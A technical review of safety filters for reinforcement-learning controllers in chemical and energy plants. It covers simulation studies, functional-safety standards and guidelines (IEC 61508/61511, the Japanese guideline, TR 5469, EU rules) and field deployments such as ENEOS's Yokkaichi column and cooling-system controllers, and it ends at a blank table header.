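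Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a car had to reach a goal among four pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter worked like model predictive shielding: it simulated up to 100 steps and treated a car at rest as the safe end state. Another used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe. They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

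The simulating filter allowed no violations in any run. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than two methods that used no filter. One of those methods ended the episode after each violation, and the other kept the expected number of violations within a set limit. Policies trained behind either filter finished with at least as much reward as policies trained with those two methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter also made training much faster, probably because the fastest driving is close to the wall and the unfiltered policies kept crashing.

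The results agree with the theorem, but the conditions were favourable because a car can make itself safe by stopping. The experiment also didn't test adding the filter to a policy trained without it, so it can't show how much training with the filter helps compared with adding it later.

### Correcting a finished policy

A policy that learns from old operating records takes no actions during training, so a filter has nothing to replace until deployment. Durkin and colleagues tested correction at deployment on their simulated polymerisation reactor, which runs away at about 365 K.

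Every 30 minutes, the policy adjusted the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The tasks were to start the reactor and to switch between two product grades, one made at 350 K and the other at 355 K. For each task, the training data came from 100 simulated runs of 100 hours each under PI controllers with random tunings, some of them poor.

They trained one policy by imitation, copying the recorded actions, and another by offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards to favour the better actions. At deployment, a learned cost function c(s, a) then adjusted each action:

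corrected a = a − η · (gradient of c with respect to a),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. In the scores below, 0 is the worst PI run for that task and 100 the best.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade change to 355 K | Grade change to 350 K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the data | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
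| Offline reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

Correction greatly improved the weak imitation policy but barely changed the average of the strong reinforcement-learning policy. Better training helped more than correction, since the uncorrected reinforcement-learning policy beat the corrected imitation policy on every task. Bad runs matter most for safety, though, and correction raised the reinforcement-learning policy's worst start-up run from 72.7 to 81.1.

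However, these scores measure control quality. The cost function is the distance of the temperature and polymer concentration from their set points, with no explicit limit such as 365 K. The correction also made the weak policy overshoot its targets early in the grade change to 350 K. All runs in that test stayed within safe bounds, but a plant would still need a separate filter that checks the limits.

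### Learning on a laboratory rig

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on physical equipment, where an unsafe action could cause damage. Before training, they used MPC calculations to find all combinations of state and action from which the system can stay within its limits. During both training and use, a filter replaced any action outside this set with an allowed one.

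The policy explored successfully and learned to control the rig stably. Because the MPC calculations were done in advance, the filter was fast enough for equipment that needs many decisions a second. However, the set was small because the rig could move in only one way. A plant section with ten important variables would have the same problem as the shield tables described earlier. There is also less need to train on the real equipment in such a section if a good simulator is available.

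### A filter that still rejects one proposal in ten

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained behind a filter for an industrial control system. The agent changes the network addresses of a water-treatment plant's controllers every few minutes so that an attacker can't map the network, but it doesn't control the process itself. A badly timed change can delay a command to a valve or pump, so a digital twin, here a neural network trained on plant records, first forecasts the effect on two tank levels and the water's acidity.

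The filter rejects an address change and keeps the old addresses if the forecast comes too close to an alarm limit or the change would take too long to install. The agent records the proposed change with a penalty of 10 for a predicted limit violation or 5 for a delay. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues warn against recording the fallback action, keeping the old addresses, instead, because the penalty would then teach the agent to avoid it.

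They make an exception when the filter intervenes because the twin or the sensor data look wrong. The learner then records nothing, since the agent's proposal did not cause the intervention. The same rule would suit a process controller, because a policy penalised whenever a thermometer fails would learn to avoid whatever it happened to be doing at the time.

In a million training steps, the agent behind the filter caused no violations. An agent trained without it caused up to 12 per episode at first and still two or three later on. But even after training, the filter rejected about 10% of proposals. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues inferred this figure from the reward. The agent would have earned 3.5 per step with no rejections but averaged 2.1, and a share m of rejections at a penalty of 10 gives

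3.5(1 − m) − 10m = 2.1, so m ≈ 10%.

If all the rejections had been for delays, the share would be 16%. Training behind a filter with a penalty therefore doesn't necessarily make interventions rare, possibly because the agent observes only three numbers, including a single score for how close the process is to its limits, and so can't always predict a rejection.

In 50 half-hour tests on a simulated plant and an emulated network, the filtered agent caused no violations, while a version without the filter caused eight. That version had also trained without the filter, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent trained with the filter would behave without it.

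In the tests, adding errors to the twin's pump and valve models after training made the filter reject more changes, but it still let five violations through in 50 runs. The system's detection rate for an attacker's probes fell from 94% to 78%. A simulator that becomes less accurate as it ages can therefore make a filter both stricter and less safe, while the policy continues to act as it learned to under the old filter.

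### Testing the policy with the filter off

A policy that often proposes dangerous actions is a problem even if the filter stays on, because every filter misses some. Suppose a filter checks once a minute and misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the policy proposes a dangerous action at 10% of checks, one reaches the plant about once a week. At 0.1%, one reaches the plant about every two years.

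For most plants, it seems best to train the policy on a simulator with the same filter and margins that the plant will use, and to include a proportional penalty. The engineers should then run the finished policy on the simulator with the filter off and count how often it breaks a limit. If it often does, they can add training episodes without the filter, in which a violation ends the episode and incurs a large penalty. They should also ensure that the policy is disconnected automatically if the filter fails or is bypassed, so that the plant never depends on the unfiltered policy.

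## What do safety standards and guidelines ask of such a filter?

Safety standards rarely let a plant owner count such a filter as protection, or spend less on other safeguards because of it. If the filter runs alongside the ordinary controls, the standards treat it as part of those controls, however well it does in tests, and require separate equipment to protect the plant.

### Integrity levels

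Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when something goes wrong. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for it is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies that standard to refineries, chemical plants and other process plants. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without protection and decide what frequency they can tolerate. They then assign the required reduction to safety functions, such as closing a feed valve when a reactor passes 110 °C.

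Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The failure limits for each level depend on how often the plant needs the function.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
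| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A filter usually belongs in the right-hand column, because it may have to block a learned policy's actions many times a day. The policy in the earlier example proposes a dangerous action at 0.1% of its one-minute checks. If the filter misses one in 1,000 of those dangerous actions, one gets through about every two years. That rate, 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, is six times the limit even for SIL 1.

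Meeting a target failure probability would not be enough either. Engineers can measure how quickly a relay wears out, but a programming error causes the same failure every time the same inputs occur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development and checking techniques for each integrity level instead of a failure probability, as the Liaison Council explains in its guideline. Brorholt and colleagues found that at least 99.9995% of runs with their oil-pump shield were safe, but that result alone would not earn the shield an integrity level.

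Both standards predate most work on learned controllers. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment, as current. The current IEC 61508 dates from 2010, but a third edition is close. IEC registered the final draft of the software part in June 2026 and scheduled the vote on part 2, which covers hardware and whole systems, to close on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures, which are a particular risk for a filter that shares equipment with the controller.

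### How much credit does a filter earn?

Engineers often use a *layer-of-protection analysis* to check whether a plant has enough safeguards. They multiply the frequency of the event that sets off an accident by the chance that each safeguard fails. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

Under IEC 61511, engineers can claim that a safeguard inside the ordinary control system reduces the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most, and the safeguard must be separate from whatever started the hazardous sequence of events. If the control system itself started the sequence, engineers can count only one such safeguard.

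Suppose a learned policy would drive a reactor towards a runaway once a year, and the company tolerates one burst vessel in 100,000 years.

| | Filter on separate equipment | Filter sharing the controller's computer, sensors or simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drives the reactor towards a runaway | Once a year | Once a year |
| Filter fails | 1 in 10 | No credit |
| Safety instrumented system (SIL 2) fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
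| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Vessel bursts | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |

The plant misses its target by a factor of ten with the shared filter, so it needs either another independent safeguard or a safety function at SIL 3.

Giving the shared filter no credit understates its value. Suppose 30% of the policy's dangerous commands come from a sensor fault that also misleads the filter. By the earlier reasoning about shared errors, the filter then misses 37% of dangerous commands, so it still cuts the risk by a factor of 2.7. But nobody knows in advance what share of dangerous commands such faults will cause, and zero credit is the only figure that an engineer can easily defend.

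The same sensor fault would be far more dangerous if it also affected the safety instrumented system. In 30% of cases only the relief valve would be left to protect the vessel, which would burst about once in 330 years. Separate sensors for the protection system would therefore improve safety much more than a better filter.

A shared filter can still improve the calculation by making the first event rarer. If operating experience shows that the policy and filter together cause trouble less than once a year, engineers can start from the lower figure. But IEC 61511 does not let them assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. That rate would just meet the target in the example, provided nobody also counts the filter as a separate safeguard.

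### The Japanese guideline

The Liaison Council's guideline deals directly with learned components in plants. Its second edition, of March 2021, appears to be the latest. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) sent it to prefectures and fire departments with a notice that presents it as advice, so it is not binding. According to the agency's summary, *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the changes include a clearer explanation of how the guideline fits with HAZOP and similar studies.

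The Liaison Council grades how reliably a learned component must avoid causing harm, on a scale of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower levels subdivide components with no SIL. The council does not allow learned components at SIL 2 or higher. A component that meets level 1 must also conform to IEC 61508 to be used at SIL 1.

The required level depends on the worst harm that a wrong output could do and on how far people are involved.

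| Worst harm | Output acts directly on the plant | A person confirms the output first | Output only informs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injuries needing medical attention, or at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
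| As above, but people can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Full assessment" means engineers must work out the integrity levels for the whole protective system, or redesign it so that a lower requirement applies. Human involvement lowers the level for moderate harm but not for fatal hazards. That seems right, because HSE estimates that an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten.

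The guideline gives much less credit to a filter than to an interlock. A filter, or "external safety mechanism" in the guideline's terms, can lower the required level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, but only if it runs all the time and its design follows an integrity-level assessment. A full assessment is still needed where the table requires one.

Independent safety systems can lower the required level more than a filter can, because they reduce the harm that a wrong output could cause. If a policy writes a reactor's set points directly and a mistake could kill someone, the policy stays in the top row even with a filter. If a proven, independent shutdown system would prevent both injury and direct damage, the policy moves to the bottom row, where the required level is 0. The owner may still choose a higher level to guard against lost production.

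### The reinforcement-learning example

In the council's worked example for reinforcement learning, a system recommends operating parameters. An operator compares each recommendation with sensor readings and experience before deciding what to do. An external safety mechanism checks the condition of the equipment and the recommended values, and interlocks and an emergency shutdown system operate independently. Because these other layers perform the safety function, the council assigns no SIL to the learned component and gives it a level between 0 and 0.2.

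The council warns that similar systems will not necessarily get the same result. This matters for a policy that runs until a filter stops it, because its outputs reach the plant without an operator's decision. Such a policy belongs in the first column of the table and the council's example in the third, so a supplier can't use the example to argue that an autonomous controller needs no integrity level.

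Developers who generate data with a simulator must fully verify that the simulator is valid. For a safety filter, they must check that it matches the plant's behaviour near the plant's limits, not only in normal running.

Before validation begins, they must also decide how to handle wrong outputs and record the decision. Otherwise, a team could find that four of 200 simulated faults were missed and then decide that 2% is acceptable. The policy must pass its tests before it starts operating, even if it will continue to learn. Once it is running, its owners must monitor it regularly, update it when equipment or procedures change, and check that the raw material, such as a new crude oil, is within the range the policy was built for.

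One of the council's concessions is that developers don't have to make dangerous recommendations as rare as possible if a filter and an operator would stop them. This is harder to justify, because every filter misses some dangerous actions.

### Where missed faults and false alarms belong

The council counts missed faults under "risk avoidance" and false alarms under "performance". In its example of a system that detects early signs of abnormality, developers must reduce missed faults as far as possible. The council sets no fixed limit on missed faults because plants have recorded few real abnormalities, but the detector should at least recognise those and clear-cut simulated ones. False alarms only have to stay below a chosen level.

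Performance has three levels of its own. At level 2, developers must meet a target, for example because it is in the contract. At level 1, they are expected to make their best effort to meet it, and at level 0 there is no target. The stricter of the two requirements, risk avoidance or performance, determines how carefully developers must build the component. A supplier therefore can't make up for missed faults by promising few false alarms.

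This division works less well for a filter than for a detector, because a filter acts on the plant. A false stop in steady running may only affect performance, by wasting a little energy. A false stop halfway through start-up could leave the plant in a dangerous state, so it should also count as a matter of risk avoidance. The council allows this kind of judgement. It suggests treating the timing of an alert as a performance requirement when the main concern is that premature alerts will reduce production.

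NITE (2022), a Japanese government testing institute, proposed that applicants whose AI had not yet been tried in the field complete the guideline's record form as a self-check. *Development of basic concept of quality management*, by Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, adapts the guideline's simple risk table to nuclear plants.

### The international documents

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers guidance but no requirements to certify against. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical adoption, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), classifies AI by its role and by how well existing safety methods apply to it.

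| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing a safety system; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) make decisions automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
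| D | Kept separate enough to have no effect on it |

A learned policy in a chemical plant most naturally belongs at level C, because its mistakes change how often the safety system has to act. The report's example classification allows learning during operation only at level D. Under that scheme, engineers would have to finish training the policy before connecting it to the plant, because they would struggle to show that a controller running a reactor has no effect on the reactor's protection.

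A filter that uses a learned simulator and serves as a safety function belongs at level A1. What its designers must do then depends on which class its technology falls into. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. For class II, they leave gaps that engineers can fill with further tests and safeguards. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report appeared. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run them can be in class I.

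According to the report, simple limits on the output can make a learned controller do little more than imitate the limiter. For equipment that responds slowly, the Bureau of Indian Standards text favours methods such as barrier functions, and the monitor must also confirm that a backup controller can still reach a safe state. This supports using the recovery checks of predictive filters rather than a fixed range for valve positions.

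A successor, TS 22440, will turn the guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will include using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. Engineers are to apply part 1 together with existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, reports that the scope has not changed from the original. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

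### European law

The European Union's rules are binding but not tailored to process plants. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. This definition could include a learned policy as well as its filter.

High-risk AI systems need risk management, event logs and human oversight. An AI safety component counts as high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on machinery and pressure equipment, or if it helps to run certain infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The infrastructure list does not name refineries or chemical plants, so the high-risk rules may not cover a policy that a chemical company builds for its own reactor. They may still cover the same software in a supplier's pressure-equipment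 package.

The Act as adopted applied these rules to infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies should check the amended text for the current dates.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets binding rules for designing, building and assessing machinery, as Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*. It applies from 20 January 2027. An outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. This requirement could affect a compressor maker that sells a learned protection function, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it covers a network that stops learning before delivery.

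### Can a complex filter be certified?

Hess and colleagues argue that filters can reduce risk in a way that engineers can prove, which is what functional-safety standards ask for. They express the risk as the product of four factors:

rate of hazardous behaviour × chance that it leads to a critical event × chance that nothing controls the event × chance of severe harm.

Suppose a policy behaves hazardously ten times a year, one in ten of these cases becomes critical, and one in ten critical events causes severe harm if it isn't controlled. With no filter or other safeguard, severe harm occurs on average once every ten years. A filter that fails to control one critical event in 100 reduces this to once every 1,000 years.

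Hess and colleagues argue for proof because testing is limited. They cite estimates that automated cars would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to demonstrate a commonly required level of safety. A proof that a filter keeps the plant in a safe set covers every command the policy could send, including those never tested. However, it holds only for the plant as modelled, as SAFTER's failures in unfamiliar surroundings showed.

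Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, accepts AI in control if people can limit, monitor and override it, but considers opaque or adaptive AI extremely difficult to justify in an independent protection function. One reason is that a validated model can become invalid when the process, its data or the model itself changes. Another is that an attacker could move a plant towards danger through small changes that each look plausible, and a filter reading the same falsified data might not detect them. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a test result, but the standards' requirement for independence supports it.

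The disagreement is largely about what counts as evidence for the model. For the filling tank, an inspector can check the pump's maximum flow and the tank's area, then calculate the rest with simple arithmetic. A detailed physical simulator of a refinery has thousands of equations and fitted parameters. No rule described here excludes it just for being complex, but someone has to justify its error limits in every state where the filter relies on it. For a learned simulator, those limits come from data that may contain no dangerous states.

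The Japanese guideline requires that engineers be able to assess an external safety mechanism with established methods, so a filter built around a neural network would probably not qualify. The Liaison Council also considers it too difficult, for now, to gain reliability by combining several learned components. TR 5469 is less strict and allows a monitor that uses AI if designers can justify its independence from the controller. It suggests using different teams, training data and hardware to avoid shared errors.

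A more promising approach is to certify only part of the filter. Finding a safe plan may take a large optimiser, but checking one only requires running it through a model and comparing the results with the limits. A small program on separate equipment could do this with a simple, pessimistic model and discard any plan that fails. Engineers would then have to certify the checker, its model and the backup controller, but not the optimiser or the policy. But a pessimistic model also rejects many good plans, just as the maximum-flow check kept the policy out of much of the filling tank.

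## What have working plants shown?

Learned controllers have run parts of several working plants, one of them for more than four years, and no published account reports a serious accident under their control. This is good evidence that such controllers can work, but almost none about safety filters, because no plant has published how often a filter intervened or whether the interventions were correct.

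### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Neither PID loops nor the plant's more advanced controls could handle the disturbances caused by changes in the weather and the feed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam.

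Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* dates the start of the project to August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The controller uses FKDPP, the reinforcement-learning algorithm mentioned earlier. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article "produced with support from Yokogawa", describes how the two companies introduced it. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. They examined the policy's actions and retrained it whenever they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The policy got direct control of the valves only after this review. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual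 takeover or any off-specification product.

The field test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced the policy's formal adoption. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control remained stable through a year in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. By 2026 the policy had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

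The companies also report that the policy used about 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column consumes. Because the comparison is with operators, it doesn't show how the policy would perform against a well-built model predictive controller.

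Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, the DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off and return to ordinary DCS control. None of these accounts mentions a simulator that forecasts the effect of each command during operation, or an automatic stop like the one Yokogawa has patented.

In an interview published by Yokogawa, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run finished without a takeover partly because people decided to leave the policy connected. That decision turned out well, but people may hesitate to use an off switch during a demonstration that everyone wants to succeed.

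The plant probably used more than one policy over the four years. The same interview article describes a more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown, and says staff were already working on another. But the 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different shutdowns.

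The published safety assessment, a 2021 example from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, covers only the stage in which operators decided whether to use the policy's recommendations. The council's guideline has more requirements for a policy in direct control. Leading project members from both companies had served on the committee responsible for that guideline, so they presumably also assessed the later, direct-control version, but the published accounts include no such assessment.

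### Kawasaki, Fadhili and Marl

ENEOS Corporation, the group's oil company, developed two larger systems with the AI company Preferred Networks and runs them at its Kawasaki refinery. The figures come from its news releases (ENEOS, 2023; ENEOS, 2024).

| | Butadiene extraction | Crude oil distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous operation since | January 2023 | January 2024 |
| Sensors | 363 | 930 |
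| Quantities controlled | 13 | 24 |
| Valves adjusted | 9 | 13 |

The butadiene system followed a two-day trial, which the companies announced in December 2021, and repeated later tests. The crude oil system also has to keep its unit steady while the refinery switches crudes. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both as in regular operation. ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026) mentions a plan to bring AI to maintenance systems, not control, at nine refineries.

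These two systems may not use reinforcement learning. The Liaison Council's 2021 example describes the companies' design as supervised regression, which would make it closer to an MPC with a learned model, though the current systems may differ.

The news releases name no safeguards. The 2021 example includes interlocks and safety valves, along with the output limits and "unknown field" signal described earlier. Its stated goal is to bring DCS alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. The releases do not give before-and-after alarm counts, which would show whether ENEOS has met that goal.

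Yokogawa has since deployed its FKDPP algorithm at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction that included training on a simulator. Engineers connected the agents through Yokogawa's existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the deployment was announced.

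Evonik Oxeno takes a more cautious approach at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, where fast models recommend an efficient way to run the plant and the operator makes the final decision. According to Evonik's *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), engineers trained the models to reproduce the results of more than a million simulated operating scenarios. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. The models don't control the plant, so there is no policy to stop, but a log of rejected recommendations would be comparable to a log of a safety filter's interventions.

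### Cooling plants that screen actions by forecast

The clearest examples of forecasting in a working facility come from cooling systems. Google (2016) describes neural networks that predicted a data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would not break any operating limit. Two years later, the system controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safety mechanisms, including a check of every command against the local control system's own limits, an automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI committed a violation, and the option for operators to leave AI control at any time. They report energy savings of around 30% after some months, but do not report how often any of the mechanisms acted.

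Researchers disagree about whether this controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, while the team behind a later system describes its own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar. The disagreement matters little for the safety filter, because both systems screen actions by their predicted effects.

That later system is the most useful case for anyone designing a filter. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic, for three months each. Every five minutes, the controller generated about 100,000 possible actions. Ten neural networks predicted energy use and 24 limited quantities over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, the controller discarded an action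 if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit.

The policy usually chose the remaining action with the best energy forecast, after a penalty for uncertainty. It used 9% less energy than the existing rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often.

A margin of one standard deviation is narrow. Even if that standard deviation accounted for all of the forecast error and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed the check would break its limit 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations in a building, but a reactor would need a much wider margin.

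The policy disconnected automatically when a violation exceeded a set tolerance or when no action passed the filter. The old controller then took over. DeepMind and Trane Technologies, which supplied the building controls, could also disconnect the policy by hand. After a manual disconnection, Trane had to flip a switch to restore the policy.

At least some of the automatic stops appear to have been false alarms. Contradictory limits sometimes left the policy with no permitted action, and faulty data also led to disconnections. The engineers found the old controller taking actions that the policy's limits forbade, so they relaxed those limits. Luo and colleagues describe these problems but do not say how many stops there were.

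The two controllers alternated daily, so the tests must also have produced plenty of data on handovers. However, the results don't show how smoothly control passed between the controllers, because the analysis left out the two hours after each handover to keep the energy comparison fair.

The 15-minute horizon was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To protect the chillers, the plant could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off safely required a two-hour forecast. The engineers used fixed rules for this decision instead.

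Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on historical data and let it control the air-cooling units of a commercial data centre for 2,000 hours in total. They report energy savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits. Because the data centre could not tolerate violations, they ran their full comparison with other methods on a test rig with 22 servers. This precaution kept the 2,000 hours of operation away from the conditions that would test a safety filter.

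### Two plants with an active fallback

At a research factory in Darmstadt, a learned controller did worse than the one it replaced. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse three days in which a policy ran a real heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. If the measured temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range (45–85 °C during production), the rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range. This fallback did not use a forecast.

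| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: policy | Real network: rules | Real network: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

Engineers had calibrated the simulator on plant data, and its gas and electricity totals over two days were within 5–6% of the measured totals. The policy's advantage still disappeared on the real network. The two real runs started from different conditions and lasted only three days, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

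Lademann and colleagues do not report how often the fallback rules took over, and their figures cover the whole period, whichever controller was running. If the rules took over several times, the policy alone might have let the temperature fall further.

A beverage plant in Mexico has longer experience with a filter that corrects actions. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* (González-Potes, Felix-Cuadras and colleagues, 2025) describes two learned agents that control the pumps while VivaWild Beverages cleans its equipment. The flow must stay at or above 1.5 litres a second, and the volume between 100 and 200 litres. A projection step replaces unsafe actions with permitted ones. The agents were trained with limits 20% stricter than those used in operation, which would mean a minimum flow of 1.8 litres a second. They have run in production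 since July 2025, and by December no violations had been reported in hundreds of cycles.

The evidence behind that record is limited. The three fully instrumented tests, one for each pipe layout, lasted about 8, 11 and 10 minutes. The design removes 70% of the sensors that touch the liquid, and a program later reconstructs the missing values with 91–96% accuracy. A brief dip below the minimum flow in ordinary production could therefore go unnoticed. The headline results also include the number of violations but not the number of corrections, so the projection step may have prevented hundreds of violations or none.

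### What a staged introduction can reveal

Most of these projects moved from simulation to limited use and then to direct control. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, sets out a typical plan. Engineers develop the policy and its safety layer on a simulator, test them with real control hardware, and then run the policy in shadow mode. They then give it supervised control of a non-critical part of the system.

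Between shadow mode and automatic control, ENEOS Materials used a stage in which operators entered the recommendations they accepted. This is more informative than shadow mode, which shows engineers what the policy would propose but not how the plant would respond. The rejected recommendations, which matter most for a filter, remain untested. If the policy made one recommendation every 15 minutes, operators judged about 17,500 in six months. The share they rejected would be a good first estimate of how often a filter would have to intervene, but the published accounts don't give it.

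*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a statistical rule for the final step, giving the policy direct control. The tests focus on conditions that could decide whether the policy is safe enough, and the results give a conservative upper bound on the risk. Depending on that bound, the plant deploys the policy, rejects it, or keeps its PID or MPC controller while the question is open. The bound would be stronger evidence than a series of completed phases, but it holds only for the range of operating stresses tested.

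### How much do four quiet years prove?

Suppose serious events under a policy happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

For four years without a serious event, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.75 events a year. A column that averaged one serious event every 16 months would still have a one-in-twenty chance of having none in four years.

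| Record without a serious event | Upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, first 35 days | 31 |
| Commercial data centre, 2,000 hours | 13 |
| Yokkaichi, four years | 0.75 |
| Yokkaichi and both Kawasaki units, about 11 years in total | 0.28 |

The last row assumes that the Kawasaki units have run continuously and without a serious event, which ENEOS has not stated. It also assumes that different controllers on different equipment have the same event rate. Even with these assumptions, the bound is far too high for a safety case. It would take 34 years without an event to support even IEC 61511's limit for an ordinary control system, which is one dangerous failure in about 11 years.

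The bound also applies to the policy, its limits, the interlocks and the operators together, so it doesn't measure the filter alone. If the policy never proposed anything dangerous, a filter that did nothing would have the same record as a perfect one. To measure the filter, engineers need to know how many dangerous proposals it received. Confirming a 95% detection rate takes 59 catches in a row, as calculated earlier, and five in a row would confirm a rate of only 55%.

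A quiet record is much better evidence about false stops. A filter that made 53 false stops a year, as in the earlier example, would have only a 0.6% chance of making none in 35 days if the stops were independent. But the record is evidence about false stops only if a filter able to stop the policy was connected, and the Yokkaichi accounts rule out only manual takeovers, not automatic stops.

### The missing counts

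None of the plants described here has published how many of its filter's interventions were justified, how many were false stops, or how many faults the filter missed. The closest evidence is the reports of zero violations at the data centre and the beverage plant, which suggest that no dangerous action caused a recorded violation but do not include how many dangerous actions the safeguards caught.

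| Plant | Controller | Published safeguards | Time in direct control | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
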